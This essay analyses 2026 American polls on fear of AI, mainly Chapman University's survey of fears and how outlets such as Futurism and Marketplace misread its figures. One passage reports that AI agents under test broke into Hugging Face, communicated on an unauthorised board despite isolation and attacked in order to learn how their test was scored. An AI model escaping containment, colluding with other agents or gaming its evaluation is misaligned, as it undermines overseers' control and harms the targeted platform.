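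YouGov asked how concerned people were about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without specifying AI, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Leaving out AI probably lowered the figure. The stronger wording might have lowered it too, since it is easier to worry about a technology that "could potentially threaten" survival than about one that will end it.

Some evidence suggests that concern about AI rose before 2026. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI causing the end of the human race had increased since March 2025. The events of summer 2026 could not have caused that earlier increase.

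### Why the totals range from half to four fifths

YouGov's survey in early April shows how much poll results about AI depend on the word used for a feeling. Respondents could choose any number of ten feelings about advances in AI, and 47% chose "concerned" while 23% chose "scared". The same people answered at the same time, so differences in the sample or the news can't explain the gap.

"Scared" is close to Chapman's "afraid", but Chapman's figures for its two leading AI items are about twice the 23% for "scared". A checklist probably produces lower figures because people can skip a word that only partly fits, while Chapman's respondents had to rate every item, and the items named a particular harm.

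Pollsters also add different answers together. The table includes Chapman's 2025 job-replacement item because the full breakdown of answers is available for it.

| Question | Strongest answer | Second answer | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce (Chapman, 2025) | 23.9% | 25.2% | 49.2% |
| Concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | 38% | 42% | 80% |
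| Anxious about the rise of AI (Verasight, June 2026) | 21% | 39% | 61% |
| Concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 38% | 35% | 73% |

All four totals combine the top two of four answers, but the second answers mean different things. Quinnipiac's second answer is "somewhat concerned", which seems closer to Chapman's third answer, "slightly afraid", than to its second, "afraid". Including "slightly afraid" brings Chapman's total to about 79%, almost the same as Quinnipiac's 80%.

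Offering a middle option can change a poll's result just as much. Pew's 52% who were more concerned than excited leaves out the 37% who were equally concerned and excited. Together, the two groups make up 89%. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, so people with mixed feelings could count as concerned.

Questions about what to do about AI show the same effect. Landymore reports that 48% of Politico's respondents agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac offered four choices. 30% of its respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. Some of those who chose to slow down might have supported a pause if they had been given only two choices.

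Finally, the other questions in each survey may have affected the answers. Quinnipiac's interviewers described what AI does and asked people how much they knew about it and how excited they were before asking how concerned they were. Chapman's respondents rated AI in the same survey as world war and the death of a loved one, and AI may have seemed less frightening by comparison. But a long list of dangers could also make people more anxious about everything on it.

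### Few people call AI the country's main problem

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, as they did in the poll of 1 to 19 July (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", has drawn 1% or less since April.

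This is compatible with half the country fearing AI's effect on politics, because a fear could reach Chapman's top ten without being anyone's greatest worry. Gallup's categories may also miss some concern about AI, since someone worried about losing work to it might answer "jobs" or "the economy".

The Argument's poll found that voters can fear AI without making it a priority. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, while 25% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it. About 2% did both, or roughly one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction.

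More surprisingly, only about a third of the voters who ranked AI highly expected extinction (2 out of 6), compared with 27% of everyone else (25 out of 94). The first group is small and the figures are rounded, so the difference may not be real. Most voters who ranked AI highly were apparently concerned about something other than extinction.

Jain argues that dangers like this stay theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. If so, Chapman's question may measure fears that have little influence on how people vote for now.

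### What happened between April and October

Six months passed between Chapman's fieldwork and the publication of its results. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

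In September, according to Landymore, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage.

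It would be natural to expect opinion to have hardened by the time Chapman published, but the questions that pollsters repeated during the year mostly don't show it:

| Repeated question, 2026 | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (February–March) | 39% (June–July) |
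| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% (February–March) | 61% (June–July) |

Only Quinnipiac's second poll came after the break-in became widely known. Its question was about daily life, and most Americans have never used Hugging Face, so the incident could have made people more afraid of AI escaping human control without affecting their answers. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be more relevant, but it has no comparable result from before July.

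Views on the pace of AI also look steady. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew found almost the same share, 63%, saying AI was advancing too quickly in February, but its respondents could say they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, the share was about 75%, so the AP-NORC result doesn't suggest a rise.

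The parties may have moved apart, though. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so, Fortune reports. The comparison is rough because different pollsters ran the two polls. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could have persuaded some Republicans that the pace was acceptable, while Democrats became slightly more worried.

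The clearest change was in opposition to local data centres, which rose by 12 points between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys. A difference between the samples can't explain the rise, because opposition went up by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who answered both.

Those same people barely changed their overall expectations of AI. Americans were apparently turning against one consequence of AI that they could see near their homes, rather than against AI in general. If Chapman had run its survey in October instead of April, the fear of AI hurting the environment might have ranked higher.

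## How news outlets reported the survey in October and November 2026

Chapman's press release of 20 October 2026 had the headline "AI Enters Americans' Top 10 Fears in Chapman's 2026 Survey". カラパイア lists the release as its source. Within two weeks, outlets had reported on the survey in English, German, Japanese, Turkish and Greek. The reports mostly got the percentages right but often misinterpreted them, usually by treating AI's first appearance in the top ten as a rise in fear.

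### The conversation on Marketplace

Marketplace covered the survey on the day it came out, in a conversation between the host Kimberly Adams and the correspondent David Brancaccio. Brancaccio said the worry was about AI's effects on whole financial and political systems. When Adams joked that he was talking about AI destroying the world, he replied that the survey was about "fear-tracking" and not fear-mongering.

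Brancaccio also gave listeners a useful warning that Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, before opposition to data centres hardened.

The summary above the transcript, "We're more afraid of AI than we are of climate change", is less precise. It is true of AI harming politics and AI hurting the economy, but Brancaccio placed AI replacing humans at work and AI harming personal relationships just behind climate change.

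The web page also has two titles. The headline above the story, "AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most", is correct. The browser tab title, "Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds", claims an increase that the survey can't show, because both AI questions in the top ten were new.

### Can a list of fears set priorities?

Towards the end, Brancaccio wondered what people were supposed to do with all these fears. "We've now triaged," he said, suggesting that those who want to improve the world treat the fears as a priority list.

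Triage in a hospital works differently. A nurse sorts patients by how badly hurt they are and how much prompt treatment would help, and a terrified patient with a sprained wrist still has to wait. For public dangers, a rough equivalent is

benefit of acting = likelihood × harm × share of the danger that action would remove.

Chapman's ranking measures none of the three. Suppose that 60% of people fear danger A, which has a 1% chance of injuring 10,000 people this year, and 20% fear danger B, which has a 50% chance of injuring 2,000. The ranking would put A first, but the expected number of injuries is 100 for A and 1,000 for B. If a year's work could remove a tenth of A or half of B, working on A would prevent 10 injuries and working on B would prevent 500.

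The real list has similar problems. The death of a loved one tied for fifth place in 2026, and no programme can eliminate such deaths, though medicine can postpone them. According to Chapman University, the top ten in 2025 included the pollution of drinking water (54.5%) and of oceans, rivers and lakes (53.5%), but neither was in the top ten in 2026. Anyone using the list to set priorities would have dropped water pollution, though there is no reason to think the water had become much cleaner.

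Brancaccio's idea is stronger if the aim is to deal with fear itself. Chapman University said in 2025 that the research team wanted to help people manage fear "in healthy and productive ways". Someone planning a public information campaign for that purpose would want to know how many people fear each thing, and the list is a reasonable place to look. Elected officials also have good reason to consider what frightens half the country, even if they conclude that the danger is small.

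But the list doesn't show which fear the public would put first, because respondents rated each fear separately and could say they feared all of them. Polls that make people choose give much lower figures. In the study Vigers described, one in ten Americans named politics as the greatest risk to their daily safety, and in The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues.

### "More scared of AI than a loved one getting cancer"

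On 26 October the news site Futurism claimed in a headline about the survey that Americans were "officially" more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer. The comparison was based on the 51.9% of respondents who feared AI harming the political process and the 51.8% who feared a loved one becoming seriously ill.

Chapman asked about serious illness, not cancer specifically. Serious illnesses also include strokes and heart failure, and people recover from many of them, including some cancers. In the article, Tangermann went further and changed "seriously ill" to "a terminal diagnosis". The survey did not measure how many people feared cancer or a terminal diagnosis.

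The headline also refers to AI in general, but the survey had several AI items, and only one of them scored higher than the illness of a loved one. AI hurting the economy, at 49.7%, ranked below both the illness (51.8%) and the death (50.6%) of a loved one. Tangermann was wrong to write that only corrupt officials and world war ranked above the two AI fears. A writer who picked the economic item could have reported that Americans fear losing a loved one more than they fear AI.

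Even for the political item, a tenth of a percentage point shows no difference. The same people answered both questions, so those who feared both, or neither, add nothing to the gap. It comes entirely from people who feared exactly one of the two. If their share of the sample is *s*, the margin of error on a gap this small is about

1.96 × √(*D* × *s* / *n*),

where *n* is 1,221 and *D* is the design effect from weighting, which was between 1.35 and 1.73 in earlier waves. None of the reports gives the share who feared both, but the margin can be worked out for several possibilities:

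| Feared both | Feared exactly one | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 50% | 4.6 to 5.2 points |
| 35% | 34% | 3.8 to 4.3 points |
| 45% | 14% | 2.4 to 2.7 points |

The first row assumes the two fears are unrelated. People who are afraid of one thing tend to be afraid of others, so a later row is probably more accurate. But even in the last row, the margin is more than 20 times the gap.

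In the most extreme case, everyone who feared a loved one's illness also feared AI's effect on politics, and the whole gap comes from about one respondent. The gap would then have disappeared if SSRS had recruited someone who feared neither in that person's place.

The headline also depended on a fall in the fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. In 2025, 58.9% reported this fear, and 55.3% were afraid of a loved one dying. If the illness figure had stayed the same, it would have ranked second in 2026, seven points above AI harming politics. The AI item has no 2025 score, so only the fear about loved ones is known to have changed.

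Tangermann advised readers to take the exact ranking "with a grain of salt" and quoted Ashley Wendell Kranjac's comment that many fears had fallen. That advice is hard to reconcile with the word "officially", or with an opening line about fear of AI reaching "a fever pitch". The illustration, a silhouette of a robot with guns, had little to do with either AI item in the top ten. Tangermann cited the Politico poll on AI destroying humanity as a similar finding, but it asked about likelihood, not fear.

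Similar coverage appeared in 2015, when Nextgov used a two-point gap in the Chapman survey to report that Americans feared robots more than death.

Marketplace, カラパイア and Madata.GR did not give a margin of error for the 2026 survey, which would have helped readers judge such claims. Media Confidential's *What American's Really Fear Most In 2025* (2025), a short blog post about the previous wave, gave the sample size and the margin of 3.6 points.

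### Reports in German, Japanese, Turkish and Greek

The German-language report, published by the Austrian news agency pressetext on 21 October, came first. Its title, *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI* ("More and more Americans are afraid of AI"), contains the same unsupported claim as Marketplace's browser title. According to its opening paragraph, more than half of respondents also see AI as harmful to the political process. Chapman asked whether they were afraid of that harm, which people can fear without believing that it is happening.

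カラパイア followed on 24 October with the full top ten. It handled the illness comparison better than Futurism did, describing fear of AI as almost level with fear of a loved one's illness or death. It also reported that regular users of AI were less afraid, and that the researchers could not tell whether use was the reason. Even so, it suggested that trying AI and learning how it works might be the first step to easing anxiety, which assumes that use does reduce fear.

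Some カラパイア readers were sceptical about other parts of the list. One was surprised that gun crime was missing from the top ten. Several mocked Americans for fearing that their country would be dragged into a world war, because they saw the United States as the side that starts the fighting. They were partly reacting to the translation. Chapman's item is about the US "becoming involved" in another world war, which doesn't specify who starts it, while the Japanese verb the site used suggests being pulled in against one's will.

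A day later, Arıcan Baş (2026) wrote in *Yapay zeka insanları korkutuyor! Artık neredeyse dünya savaşına dahil olmak kadar korkutucu*, for the Turkish broadcaster TGRT Haber, that AI had become almost as frightening as being part of a world war. The article's summary adds that fear of AI is growing every day. World war was 6.1 points ahead of AI harming politics, which is more than the margin of error for any plausible overlap between the two fears. Unlike Futurism, which reported a difference where there was a tie, TGRT Haber understated one of the few real differences in the top ten.

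The Greek site Madata.GR published its report on 2 November and credited another Greek site, Gazzetta. The report was one of the more careful accounts, noting that the survey had included specific questions about AI for the first time and that the lower fear among regular users did not prove that using AI reduces fear. Yet it concluded that AI's high position pointed to a significant shift in American society's priorities, although questions asked for the first time can't show a change. Its introduction also said that 51.9% were worried about AI's effects, without mentioning that the figure covered only effects on the political process.

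Ayhan's Turkish translation of the Phys.org article appeared a day later and kept close to Chapman's release. The four accounts below all reported that people who use AI more are less afraid of it, but two did not mention that the questions were new:

| Report | Called the AI questions new | Described users as less afraid | Suggested a change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, 20 October | No | Yes, without figures | AI is "climbing the ranks" |
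| カラパイア, 24 October | No | Yes, 46% against 55% | The result reflects changes in modern society |
| Madata.GR, 2 November | Yes | Yes, 46% against 55% | A shift in priorities |
| Ayhan, 3 November | Yes | Yes | A rise in fears about AI |

Madata.GR and Ayhan both told readers that the questions were new but still described a change. Chapman's release may have encouraged this, because saying that an item "enters" a top ten suggests that it ranked lower before. Bader's comments about rising fears of biological warfare and terrorism, which Ayhan included in full, could have had the same effect, though the percentages for both had fallen.

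Several of these outlets used AI to produce parts of their coverage. pressetext and カラパイア illustrated their reports with pictures from OpenAI's image generator, and the site that published Ayhan's translation labels the summary at the top as AI-generated.

### A comparison of several surveys

On 16 November, the research site Our World in Data published a more cautious report on public opinion. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys rather than relying on one, because small changes to a question or its answer choices can change the result substantially.

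In all five surveys, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The gap varied with the answer choices. The Pew and Gallup surveys both included a middle option, and only 9% chose the positive answer in each. In Pew's survey, 52% chose the negative answer.

The title is a little too strong, because at least one poll, conducted by HarrisX in July, found more favourable views of AI than unfavourable ones. But that poll looks like an exception, and agreement among five surveys with different wording is better evidence of the general mood than a rank in any one of them.

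Chapman's fear question could not have produced a result like Roser's, because it offers no positive answer. Someone who expects AI to improve American politics and someone who has never thought about the subject would both have to tick "not afraid".
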